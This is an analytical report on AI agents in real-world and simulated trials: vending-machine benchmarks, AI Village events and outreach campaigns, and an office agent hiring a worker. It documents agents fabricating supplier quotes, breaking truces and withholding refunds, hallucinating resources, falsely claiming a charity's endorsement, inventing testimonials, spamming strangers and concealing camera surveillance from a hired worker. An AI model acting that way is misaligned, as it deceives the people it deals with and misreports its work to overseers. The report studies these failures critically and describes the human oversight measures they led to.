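Newer Claude models have behaved very differently in Andon Labs' simulations. The current version of the simulation adds suppliers that try to take advantage of the agent, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. BusinessDay reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017 in a simulated year, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Claude did this partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

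Claude Opus 5 went further, making up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and breaking 11 truces with rival sellers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It paid customers just $8.54 in refunds in a competitive version of the simulation. This behaviour counts against the idea that training a model to be a helpful assistant must make it a pushover.

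The comparison with Claudius is loose, however. According to BusinessDay, Opus 4.6's instructions in the simulation were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, a much stronger demand than Claudius's instruction to generate profits. The people it dealt with were also simulated, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* points out that a model can rationalise bad behaviour if it does not think its actions affect real people. When Claude Opus 4.8 declined to fix prices, the reason seemed to be the risk of penalties built into the simulation. So a model that withholds refunds from simulated customers might still give a free drink to a friendly colleague on Slack.

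### Customers who wanted to win

One objection is that the customers were trying to break the system. Anthropic concedes that its employees are "not entirely typical customers" and says they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. People usually made several such attempts a day at each of Andon Labs' deployments. Andon Labs values these attempts as free safety testing but accepts that they may make the deployments somewhat less realistic. The newspaper's reporters were explicitly invited to find weaknesses.

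This is a fair objection to treating the losses as a forecast, because an ordinary customer is unlikely to write 140 messages or forge board papers to get a free drink. None of these accounts reports how often customers who weren't testing the agent got a discount they shouldn't have, so the size of the problem in an ordinary shop is unknown.

Still, some of the failures took customers very little effort to cause. An agent that sells $50 of credit for $1 will lose money to anyone who accepts the offer, whether or not they meant to trick it. The agents also had some protection in the offices, where colleagues warned them about the onion law and the minimum wage, and most large purchases went through Andon Labs' staff. A shop open to the public would probably attract fewer pranksters, but it could attract thieves who wanted the MacBooks, and there would be nobody on Slack to warn the agent.

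## Could agents get volunteers to put on a public event?

Agents in the AI Village have organised two public events in San Francisco. In June 2025, they tried to gather 100 people to celebrate a story, and about 25 came to a park. In June 2026, newer models had a rented venue, $1,000 and help from an experienced organiser, and 15 people came. The agents prepared the second event much better than the first. For both, they depended heavily on a few willing people, above all Larissa Schiavo, who hosted the first event as a volunteer and spent a week working on the second.

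### A story for 100 people

The agents helped choose the first goal. After they finished a charity fundraiser, the staff let them decide what to do next, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. The agents wanted to write an interactive story. When the staff hinted that this was a little modest for a team of leading models, the agents added a suggestion from Twitter, an event for 100 people. AI Digest made the combination the agents' official goal in mid-May 2025.

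The team began with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4 replaced GPT-4.1 within about a week. The agents ran for two hours each weekday and had no money.

In the first hours, GPT-4.1 wrote "Resonance", a story about Elian, who discovers that a futuristic government is harvesting its citizens' energy. Sonnet 3.7 put the story into slides, with points where the audience would vote on what happened next. The agents then had the harder task of finding a place, an audience and someone to read the story aloud.

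### Eight emails and no venue

o3 took on the search for a venue and started by making up a budget. Over the whole project, the agents sent eight emails to venues: one from o3, three from Sonnet 3.7 and four from Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 was already negotiating with one venue when it learned that the price was $7,500. Others required permits, charitable status or more notice than the agents could give, as AI Digest records in its timeline. Oakland's public library had a suitable free room, but it closed at 5:30 p.m. on Saturdays and the agents planned to start at 7.

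The library did not reply to the agents' emails, so Opus 4 decided someone had to phone. None of the agents could make calls, although o3 insisted it could. Sonnet 3.7 asked the staff to do it. Ten minutes later, a viewer offered to make the call instead, then pointed out that the agents could book online. They began booking online, but also tried to open accounts with several internet phone services in case they had to call other venues.

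On 10 June, eight days before the event, the agents still had not secured a venue. The staff told them to stop looking, pick a public park, skip the permit and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park.

AI Digest suspects that the venue search would have gone much better with one of the Claude models in charge. That is plausible, because o3 had made up a budget and a phone. The agents also sent only about one email every three working days. But better emails would not have compensated for the lack of money, since venues had ordinary reasons to turn away a group that couldn't pay.

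### Four days looking for 93 people

The agents lost even more time to a mailing list of 93 contacts that did not exist. This began when o3 mentioned the list and told Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet 3.7 took this as an instruction to create the file, so it made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.

All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the missing contacts, although several people told them more than once that there had never been a list. o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its inbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the Village's help desk. Sonnet 3.7's version also included three venues, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets. On 13 June, a staff member told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the sign-ups and that the rest had copied the mistake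 into their notes.

In AI Digest's own review of the year, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Shoshannah Tekofsky estimates that the list wasted more than eight of the 48 hours that each agent ran. She blames sycophancy, because the other agents agreed with o3 instead of checking its claims.

Anthropic's shopkeeper had the opposite weakness, since it usually gave way as soon as an employee corrected it. The Village agents could read one another's messages about the list, and each had the list in its own notes, so a person who said it did not exist was contradicting all their other evidence. Volunteers could do little to help an agent that would not believe them about its own files.

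### Sign-ups and a host

Meanwhile, real people struggled to sign up. The agents made several forms that the public could not open, and o3 kept sharing links with part of the address missing. After dozens of attempts, viewers taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory. Two days before the event, the agents thought nobody had signed up. Opus 4 then opened the form's responses and found eight, which had come in while the team was looking for 93 contacts that did not exist.

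The staff had arranged for someone to livestream the event but told the agents to find their own host. Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both said yes. This is one of the few requests in these experiments where we know both how many people were asked and how many agreed. The result is encouraging, but both people had already chosen to attend.

Neither of them hosted the event. Sonnet 3.7 had also tweeted a request for a host, and Schiavo answered it first. Sonnet 3.7 had spent weeks building up its Twitter account, which had more than 400 followers by the time AI Digest wrote its recap, so it found a host largely through its own work.

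### The event from the host's side

In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes working for the agents. She had spent much of that year working with Eleos AI Research, a group that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights, and she had vaguely heard of the Village. She volunteered mainly out of curiosity, but she also thought it might be useful to have examples of people helping AI agents in good faith when little was at stake. She expected many others to ignore the request as spam or to agree and then not turn up. Her cooperation is therefore a poor guide to how a typical San Francisco resident would have responded.

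The agents' first message to her was good. Fifteen minutes after she offered to help on 17 June, Sonnet 3.7 emailed her the place, the time and a list of duties: read the story aloud, run three votes and lead a short discussion. It also mentioned a step-by-step guide for hosts, but she never received it.

When she didn't reply at once, the agents noted that they had waited 17 minutes, listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and considered sending an urgent reminder. She wrote to them three times between 1:25 and 2:36 that afternoon, asking for the guide and offering to talk. The agents didn't answer because they had gone offline. Their daily session normally began at 11 a.m. and lasted two hours, so her first email probably missed them by about 25 minutes. The operators set those hours, but an agent could have told her when to expect a reply.

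The agents came back online at 6 p.m. the next day, an hour before the event. At 6:08, Schiavo received the slides, two posters and a QR code that did not work. By then she had decided to go to the park anyway. Sonnet 3.7 had started the slides weeks earlier, so the agents could have sent her at least a draft sooner.

Schiavo brought a laptop and a satellite internet terminal because mobile reception in the park is very bad, and she used her earphones as a microphone for the livestream. She doesn't report that the agents asked her to bring any of this. The person running the stream, a friend of the Village's developers, arrived on time. Most of the audience were people Schiavo knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, though one guest said they had flown in from Texas. She doesn't say how many came because of her, so the agents shouldn't be credited with recruiting everyone there.

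She began reading at 7:05, after agreeing on a short delay with the agents. She counted out loud at each vote so the agents could get the result from the stream. The first branch the audience chose led to a passage that made no sense. She reported this in the Village's chat, and the agents corrected the slides while everyone waited.

After the story, the agents decided to thank Schiavo with food, and she suggested cheese pizza. They tried one delivery website after another, but they had no payment card and never managed to place an order. While they were still trying, a man from a running group's picnic came over and, by coincidence, offered the audience three spare cheese pizzas.

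She would have been delighted to have Sonnet 3.7 on a group project, but she found o3 bossy, and it claimed that it could go to the park and read the story itself. She still wanted to continue. When the agents proposed a follow-up event with cake, she offered to buy the cake and up to $100 of other supplies, and Eleos offered $250. AI Digest confirms that an encore picnic took place.

### How many came, and how long it took

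AI Digest's recap gives the attendance as 23, while its AI-written timeline puts it at about 25. Schiavo mentions both "20-odd people" and "25 or so". The staff's exact figure of 23 is probably the best one. Counting Schiavo and the person running the stream would explain the higher number, but none of the accounts confirms that they were counted. The agents reached 23% of their target, or 25% using the higher count. On the day of the event, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been working with a forecast of 21%.

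The accounts also seem to differ on the length of the project, which is 26 days in the recap and 33 in the timeline. The 33 days run from the official start on 16 May to the event on 18 June. The recap appears to count only weekdays, starting on 14 May, when the agents were already planning the event during a break between goals. That would also explain why the staff ended the venue search on day 20 in the recap. The date in the timeline is 10 June, which was the twentieth weekday counting from 14 May.

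### A week, $1,000 and a helper

The staff set the second goal on 8 June 2026. The main account is AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). It is another AI-written summary, so its details are less certain than those that both the staff and the host reported in 2025.

The team consisted of Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They could organise any event that people could attend at a venue in San Francisco. The staff set no attendance target. They assigned Schiavo to the agents for a week, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., with $1,000 to spend at the agents' request. She could object to their ideas or suggest alternatives.

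GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day" and Opus 4.8 a showcase of the Village's work, and the team combined the two. Schiavo offered them two venues, one for about 150 people and one for about 300. They chose the smaller one, The Fold, and she signed the rental agreement. By the middle of the first afternoon, the venue had been paid, the event was set for Saturday 13 June from 7 to 10 p.m., and a sign-up page was online. Opus 4.8 noticed that the team had the wrong street for the venue and corrected it before the address went on the flyers.

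The agents planned live demonstrations, in which they would speak to guests through text-to-speech software, and stations where people could make things with them. One attraction was the Artifact Wall, a projected web page that would show guests' haikus and headlines as they came in. Schiavo suggested it, and Claude Fable 5, which joined the team on the second day, built it.

Fable 5 also reviewed all the materials from the point of view of an imaginary guest named Sam, who was shy, not technical and unwilling to ask for help. It found that Sam would get stuck at one station and that a sign showed out-of-date times. The agents fixed both problems the same day. There is no similar check in the accounts of the 2025 event.

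Schiavo did the physical work. She shopped at Costco, and when her printer broke she had the materials printed at a FedEx shop. The day before the event, she went to The Fold to test the Wi-Fi, projector, microphones, slides and QR codes. The QR codes worked this time. Two of her friends agreed to help with the demonstrations and games. AI Digest does not report how many requests the agents made or how much Schiavo spent. If she used the whole budget, the event cost about $67 per guest, not counting her time.

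Schiavo also gave the agents many instructions. She told them to tidy their files, and they cut these to one main document. After she objected to their rule against QR codes on printed material, they dropped it within an hour. When she wanted a one-page guide for her friends, Opus 4.8 wrote it within minutes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash promptly announced the same file. In effect, an experienced organiser was working with a fast but sometimes repetitive office team, so the week is weaker evidence about agents directing people than one might expect from the staff's instructions.

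### Fifteen guests and a coat hanger

More than 70 people signed up to attend, but only 15 came, filling a tenth of the venue.

Fable 5 missed the event it had helped organize because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US government export control directive. The remaining agents took over its duties.

The agents were less dependable once the guests had arrived. When Schiavo gave the cue for the welcome, Opus 4.8 was condensing its notes and took 69 seconds to respond. The agents then had to repeat their lines because they had left out the command that turned text into speech. Schiavo called Kimi K2.6 twice before it delivered its part. It went silent again during the next demonstration, so she suggested improvising, and Opus 4.8 covered for it. Two days earlier, the agents had rehearsed the same demonstration among themselves, without a host or audience, and made no mistakes.

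The agents also had trouble seeing what was going on in the room. A guest called Toshi complained that the evening felt generic, then held a coat hanger up to the camera. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 as a blank white rectangle. Opus 4.8 told Toshi that the event felt bland because the agents couldn't see the room and had been "over-optimizing to not embarrass ourselves". This is plausible, since the plan was full of fallbacks, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause.

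The guests contributed 13 pieces to the Artifact Wall, including a plan for a Dead Sea oceanographers' banquet at a dim sum restaurant. The cake read "AI Village Feild Day", and Opus 4.8 joked about the misspelling. Afterwards, Kimi K2.6 concluded that it should never condense its notes when it was due to speak, and another agent suggested that someone step in whenever a colleague had been silent for about 30 seconds.

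### What changed in a year

| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from goal to event | 33 days | 5 days |
| Agents' running time | 48 hours | 36 hours |
| Money from the operators | None | $1,000 |
| Host | Volunteer, found the day before | Assigned helper from day one |
| Venue | Public park, after weeks of searching | Rented room, on the first afternoon |
| Sign-ups | 8 two days before | More than 70 in total |
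| Guests | 23 to 25 | 15 |

Preparation went better in 2026. The agents took less time, the host had what she needed before the day, and the team caught several mistakes that would have misled guests. AI Digest reports nothing like the 2025 search for the mailing list. But fewer people came, and the person running the event still had to wait for agents to respond. The models, the helper and the audience had all changed since 2025, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

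Schiavo's help best explains how quickly the agents got a venue in 2026. In 2025, they had to find one that would accept an unknown group with no money. In 2026, they chose between two that she had already found, and she could sign a contract and pay. The 2025 models might well have managed that choice too. AI Digest introduces its account of the week by saying the agents worked "almost entirely autonomously" after the first message, which leaves out much of her work.

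AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes a week in February 2026 when newer agents, without an assigned helper, tried to recruit volunteers to clean Devoe Park in New York and part of Dolores Park, the San Francisco site of the first event. Some of the old problems came back. The agents struggled for hours with a sign-up form, and they postponed the Dolores Park clean-up because the city's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice. Two days before the Devoe Park clean-up, they discovered that their documents would have sent volunteers to a park three miles away.

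Thirteen people still signed up, ten of them for Devoe Park. Nobody answered the agents' formal requests for human helpers, but a volunteer named Alice found the project online, promoted it on Tumblr and organised a group of four. She also cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026) records that the staff later told the agents the clean-up had gone ahead, but did not tell them how many people turned up. Even with better models, the agents evidently still needed a capable local ally. This time they had to wait for one to appear, whereas in June the staff gave them one on the first day.

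The models deserve more of the credit for the quality of the preparation. Opus 4.8 noticed that the address was wrong and Fable 5 imagined a shy guest, both without prompting from Schiavo. Tekofsky's review also supports this explanation, since it reports that o3 made up phones and budgets, while the staff had not seen the later GPT-5.2 do this. The improvement is more impressive because the chat was closed, so the 2026 agents no longer had viewers to teach them how to paste a link. But Schiavo was available all week to answer questions and test what they built, so she may have prevented some mistakes that the record doesn't show.

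Neither better models nor a better helper brought in more guests, perhaps partly because the novelty had worn off. A repeat of the Village's charity fundraiser also raised much less than the original. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes most of that drop to people being less excited to follow along, and gives the worn-off novelty as part of the explanation. The viewers who helped the agents through the chat in 2025 also had a reason to attend and see how the event turned out.

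The large number of sign-ups in 2026 complicates this explanation, because many people were interested enough to fill in a form. By the second day the page listed 37 people as going. However, AI Digest, which operated the agents, had promoted the event in its newsletter, so much of that interest may have come from its mailing list rather than from anything the agents did. The agents also had less freedom to recruit. Binksmith explains that by June 2026 they needed staff approval before contacting people who hadn't written to them first, a rule that followed earlier trouble with unwanted emails.

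Both audiences were mostly people who already cared about AI or knew someone involved, so neither event shows that agents can attract the general public. The 2026 figures also show that people who sign up for a free event often don't come. Two days before the first event, the agents had eight sign-ups, and 23 guests eventually came, partly because a host's friends attended. A year later the agents had about nine times as many sign-ups, but the summary of that week doesn't mention any attempt to remind them.

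## What happened when agents emailed strangers?

The guests at the two San Francisco events had chosen to come, but the AI Village's agents also contacted people who had not agreed to take part in anything. The agents asked these strangers for donations, survey answers, endorsements and publicity, and very few complied. Most of the help seems to have come from people who already followed the project. In December 2025, several well-known programmers objected to receiving thank-you emails from the agents, and the operators restricted whom the agents could contact.

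The published figures have large gaps:

| Campaign | Messages sent | Delivered | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity fundraiser, April–May 2025 | No count | No count | No count | $1,984 from up to 26 donors |
| Research survey, September 2025 | No total; more than 25 to professors | No count | Almost none from professors | 39 responses |
| Benefits tool, October 2025 | To more than 50 charities | No separate count | 2 refusals | No known users |
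| Puzzle game, November 2025 | 120–150 | Accounts conflict | No count | About 25 visitors |
| Acts of kindness, December 2025 | Hundreds | No count | A few, including 1 warm reply and 2 complaints | Operators ban unsolicited email |
| Second fundraiser, April 2026 | No count | No count | No count | $510 from 17 donors |

### Donations from people already watching

The Village's first goal, set on 2 April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. The agents raised $1,984 over 38 days. The campaign's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, and $503 from nine supporters for the Malaria Consortium. Some people may have given to both, so there were at most 26 donors, who gave an average of at least $76 each.

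Claude Sonnet 3.7 did most of the useful work. In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky reports that it set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, held a public question-and-answer session and sent out a press release. Its most popular tweets were about mosquito executives panicking over malaria donations. The other agents achieved much less. o1 tried to build a reputation on Reddit so it could post about the campaign, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot.

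Email contributed little. AI Digest describes several agents typing the subject line into the recipient field, and o1 never managed to send its first message. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a whole email thanking donors, because thanks tend to bring in further gifts, and then made up an address to send it to.

Nobody published how many people the agents asked for money, so the share who gave is unknown. Nobody published how many donors were already watching the agents either, although Tekofsky later wrote that viewers had been the main source of donations. The fundraiser therefore shows that an agent can collect money from an audience that finds it interesting, but it provides very little evidence about how strangers respond to an appeal from an AI.

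### A survey without an experiment

In September 2025, the operators gave six agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents chose to study how much people trust an AI's recommendations and whether its personality affects that trust. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a design with three factors, two with three settings and one with two, which combined to give 18 conditions, or versions of the AI's behaviour to compare. Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that the study needed 126 participants, or seven per condition.

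The plan relied on money and premises that the agents did not have. Sonnet 3.7 hallucinated rooms and time slots for the sessions. AI Village's *Research Robots* explains that the operators stepped in because the agents were about to promise participants payment, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which existed. The confidentiality promise was especially misleading because the Village publishes nearly everything its agents do. After a staff member pointed this out, the agents warned participants that anyone could read their responses.

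The operators also paid to upgrade the survey account, which had been limited to ten responses, and reminded the agents that they could recruit through Twitter, email and human helpers. Sonnet 3.7 ran a large email campaign, but it had invented most of the addresses. Opus 4.1 wrote personal messages to more than 25 professors at universities such as MIT and Stanford, but almost none took part. A human helper posted the survey on only one of the eight Discord servers the agents had in mind.

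The survey drew 39 responses, mostly from men aged 25 to 34 with degrees. Neither report breaks the responses down by how participants found the survey. Sonnet 3.7's Twitter post is a likely source, because the model's followers already knew about the Village and most of its emails could not be delivered.

The agents could not answer their question from the results. They had asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year so that they could assign people to conditions, but they never built the assignment step. As a result, they had no groups that had seen different versions of the AI to compare. Even if the step had worked, each of the 18 conditions would have had about two people.

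The 39 participants gave their time to a study that was missing its central feature, and the agents discovered this only when they exported the data. AI Village points out that students make similar mistakes in their first experiments. It also calls the recruitment "no mean feat", which seems fair, but only as a comment on the agents' ability to find people.

### An endorsement made from two refusals

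The following month, the operators asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Opus 4.1 built a web tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the Claude models promoted it by email. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports that they wrote to more than 50 charities and received no responses, but Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two. Two representatives of Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, replied separately to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the tool down. Tekofsky's account is more reliable because she traces each reply, whereas a language model wrote AI Digest's summary.

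Opus 4.1 understood that the charity Heifer had turned it down. Sonnet 4.5, however, reasoned that a polite refusal meant Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The agents repeated this claim in dozens of emails and kept adding to it. Sonnet 4.5 told GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had adopted the tool and that one or two other charities were about to. Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was using the tool around the world, although its notes still included the rejection.

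Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. Her best guess is that the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. A charity that took such an email seriously would have had to contact Heifer to learn that it was false.

The agents' next goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. They built one in the style of *The New York Times*' Connections, in which players sort 16 words into four groups, and promoted it to journalists, podcasters, schools and health organisations. The agents again made things up, usually after their first five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations across the country were using the game. Opus 4.1 described teachers who used it as a warm-up, and Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials and player numbers. Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start, telling the makers of one gaming channel that it had followed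 them "for years".

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only truthful emails, and Tekofsky suggests it may be the Village's most reliable model. But it sent only seven, so it may have stopped before the point where the others began making things up.

The agents tried to send about 300 emails across the two goals. Tekofsky writes that they had invented most of the addresses and that only a few dozen messages reached a person. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* gives much higher figures, based on the agents' own reports. Haiku 4.5 reported that all 60 of its emails to health organisations had arrived, and an agent identified only as Opus reported that six of its 29 had bounced. That would make 83 deliveries for the game alone. The two counts may measure different things. Haiku 4.5 often guessed that an organisation had an address beginning with "wellness", and a message to such an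 address might not bounce even if nobody reads it.

The agents also claimed that 29% of the 60 emails to health organisations, or about 17, led to a click on the link. Yet the game had only about 25 visitors in total, and the agents attributed roughly half of its traffic to email. Some people may have clicked more than once. Even 25 visitors is few for 120 to 150 emails, and nobody recorded whether any visitors came back the next day.

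### A thank-you on Christmas Day

On 22 December 2025, Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, asked the ten agents then running to carry out random acts of kindness for a variety of people. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes how the agents turned this into a bulk email campaign. Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you messages on the first day and 31 on the second. The agents developed a strict procedure for proving that they had sent each email, but it did not show whether the recipient appreciated it.

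By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts. Some were messages of appreciation to one another, so it is unclear how many strangers were involved. The only confirmed positive response came from Laurie Blake, who runs a chair-caning business in Canada. Under Binksmith's rule, nearly all the other acts should not have counted.

That morning, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a programmer who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the Village's public logs. Opus 4.5 found a change Pike had made to Go's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and added ".patch" to the page's web address. This brings up a plain-text version that includes the author's email address, even if the author hides it on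 their profile. Opus 4.5 then spent about six minutes filling in, checking and sending the email.

The email praised Pike's software and books over several paragraphs. Pike posted it on the social network Bluesky, where he swore at the people responsible and accused them of wrecking the planet and society while having "vile machines" thank him for trying to make software simpler. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," he wrote.

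Another programmer, Dan Abramov, also objected. He told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed this. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop." Opus 4.5 had emailed three famous programmers that morning, and at least two of them objected.

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, agreed that the experiment was an interesting test of what the models could do, but objected to its use of other people's time. He thought Tekofsky's article about the false claims missed the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes. He thought the operators were wrong to let the agents email charities and journalists without a person reviewing each message, and argued that interrupting a stranger should remain a "uniquely human decision". He also criticised the sender's name, "Claude Opus 4.5",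 because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

Binksmith replied on Twitter that the agents had not been emailing many people until recently, so his team had not really dealt with the problem. He said the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and should probably have done so during the poverty goal. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but admitted people's reactions were "more negative than we would have predicted". The warning signs were older than his reply implies, since Sonnet 3.7 had run its large survey campaign in September and his own organisation had published its article about the 300 emails five weeks before the rule.

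The ban took effect on 26 December. The agents started preparing contributions to open-source software instead, and within 40 minutes Binksmith had also ruled out unsolicited code and comments on GitHub. The agents probably read the recipients' complaints only after the ban, so the campaign probably ended because of the operators rather than the complaints. AI Digest's summary implies that the agents changed course after reading the complaints, but it dates their discovery of them to before Opus 4.5 had emailed van Rossum, and it quotes an agent saying that the complaints supported Binksmith's new policy.

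### Who bears the cost

An agent can write an email with almost no effort, but the recipient has to open it, work out who sent it and decide whether to answer. If it includes claims about other organisations, someone has to check them. People who come to an AI-run event or shop can leave, but Pike and van Rossum could not have declined the emails in advance because they had no reason to know that an agent was looking for their addresses.

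Disclosure does not solve this. The email to Pike named the model and the project and warned that conversations with the system are public by default, but he had to open it to find that out. The warning also made complaining awkward, because a complaint could become part of the experiment. AI Digest's public timeline quotes both Abramov and van Rossum.

Outsiders can be harmed even if they never receive another message. Heifer's staff had said no twice, but the agents still used the charity's name to promote the tool in emails that Heifer had not seen and so could not object to.

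Binksmith is probably right that the December emails wasted little time in total. People email strangers all the time, and a thank-you note takes less than a minute to read. This is a good defense of one small project, but it weakens as more people run agents that can send hundreds of messages a week. It also misses part of Pike's complaint, because he was angry that machines were thanking him at all, not that he had lost a minute.

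The operators' main defence is that public trials reveal behaviour that closed tests miss. Tekofsky argues that standard tests measure narrow skills and can't show what an agent does with a computer, internet access and an open-ended goal. Binksmith made the same case after the Pike episode. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Hawking quotes him as calling such observation "generally valuable and important", and is openly sarcastic about the claim.

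The Village's results support part of this defence. Few people would have thought to test whether agents could turn a polite refusal into a claim of global endorsement over dozens of emails. However, most of those emails never reached anyone, and Tekofsky could study the false claims just as well. Operators could hold all outgoing mail and still learn what agents write, whom they choose to contact and how often they invent an address. Andon Labs did something similar when it secretly played the wholesaler for Anthropic's shopkeeper agent.

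Finding out how people respond to emails requires actually sending them. Heifer's refusals set off the whole chain of false claims, and the programmers' anger surprised even the operators. But a small number of reviewed emails could have produced such responses, so this defence justifies some contact with outsiders much better than it justifies sending hundreds of unchecked messages.

### Approval before contact

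The operators later replaced the December ban with an approval system. An agent must now submit the recipient and the text before it contacts someone new or posts on a website meant for people. Binksmith says that staff approve a message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the system because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

This meets Willison's demand for human review, and it should prevent most of what happened in 2025. A reviewer would probably have rejected a 20th thank-you note, and could have asked for proof of Heifer's endorsement. But staff still decide for recipients whether an email is worth reading, and in December they misjudged how people would feel. The system puts the Village in roughly the same position as any organisation that sends unsolicited email, with a person who can be held responsible for each message.

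The rule also depends on the agents following it. Willison first thought the operators should have cut off the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for a new one, so instructions would be necessary either way.

A stricter solution would be to contact only people who had asked for help. After a community member suggested this, the agents worked on it on the day of the ban. Within hours they had built a web form with consent checkboxes and asked Binksmith to approve it, but they received no answer before the session ended.

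The agents got the approval tool in April 2026, partway through the repeat of the charity fundraiser. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that a software fault wiped out the first day's requests and that later approvals were slow. The total rose from $300 to $510 by the end of the campaign. AI Digest does not say how many requests the staff approved or whether any approved message led to a donation, so these figures can't show whether reviewed emails work better.

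The 17 donors gave an average of $30, less than half the 2025 average. The number of donors fell by no more than about a third, so smaller gifts account for much of the drop in the total raised. Tekofsky's explanation that people were less excited this time could account for both declines, since keen followers may have given larger amounts as well as more often.

The agents again gave the public false information, this time by mistake. They believed that the 2025 campaign had raised only $232 and announced that they had beaten it. After Binksmith corrected them, one agent published the real total in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*. The agents' campaign also offered donors a thank-you letter generator, and a supporter called Minuteandone pointed out that the letters did not really come from the agents. The agents fixed this and the other faults Minuteandone reported.

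By then, the agents had shifted much of their effort from people to other AIs. In March 2026 they spent a week contacting AI agents outside the Village, and AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* reports live conversations with more than 15 of them. They also directed most of their April fundraising at other AIs, which they can do without approval. Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small agent blogging site with 37 writers.

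## Could agents hire people for one-off jobs?

An agent with money can offer to pay strangers, which the AI Village's agents could not do in their emails. Andon Labs' office agent, Bengt, used a phone, a camera and a bank account to hire a man, who assembled gym equipment as asked. The RentAHuman marketplace opened at the start of February 2026 and soon listed hundreds of thousands of people for hire, but there is much less evidence that agents gave many of them work or paid them for it.

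### How Bengt got a gym assembled

Andon Labs had given the agent Bengt a computer with full internet access, which it had used to build a business in a day. According to ProgKids, Bengt also had unrestricted access to a bank account and could watch the office's security cameras. Andon Labs then told Bengt, which could not do physical work, to get a small gym assembled on the office roof.

The agent Bengt searched the internet for someone to do the work, and by the end of the week a worker called Vadim had arrived. Bengt phoned him with instructions and watched his progress through its camera. It then paid him and left him a very good review. Andon Labs says the pay was ten times the minimum wage.

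This is a clear advance on the 2023 TaskRabbit test, in which a researcher did all of GPT-4's browsing. But the job suited an agent, because gym equipment usually comes with assembly instructions and a camera can show whether it is standing. Because the pay was generous, it is also hard to tell whether Bengt could have found someone at an ordinary rate.

Bengt didn't tell Vadim that it was an AI or that it was watching him. When Andon Labs' staff phoned Vadim afterwards, he had already guessed that Bengt was an AI, because it "sounded like a bot" when it called to confirm the details. He thought it was funny and had no complaints. Booking had been easy and payment fast, and gig work already seemed fairly automated to him. His approval is weak evidence, though, because he was speaking to the company whose agent had just paid him very well.

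Not mentioning the camera seems the more serious omission. A worker may recognise a synthetic voice, but he can't tell from a phone call that the caller can also see him.

### Rules for an AI employer

Andon Labs counts both omissions as mistakes and promises that next time Bengt will disclose that it is an AI and that it is watching. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave, does not cover what Claude should do when it employs someone. Andon Labs calls this a blind spot and, in response, wants a constitution for AI employers. Apart from the two disclosures, the company mostly invites suggestions about what Bengt should learn before it hires again.

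The two rules would cost an employer almost nothing and would let a worker refuse the job if he objected to either condition. But they would not help him if he fell off the roof or was never paid, when he would need a person or company he could hold responsible.

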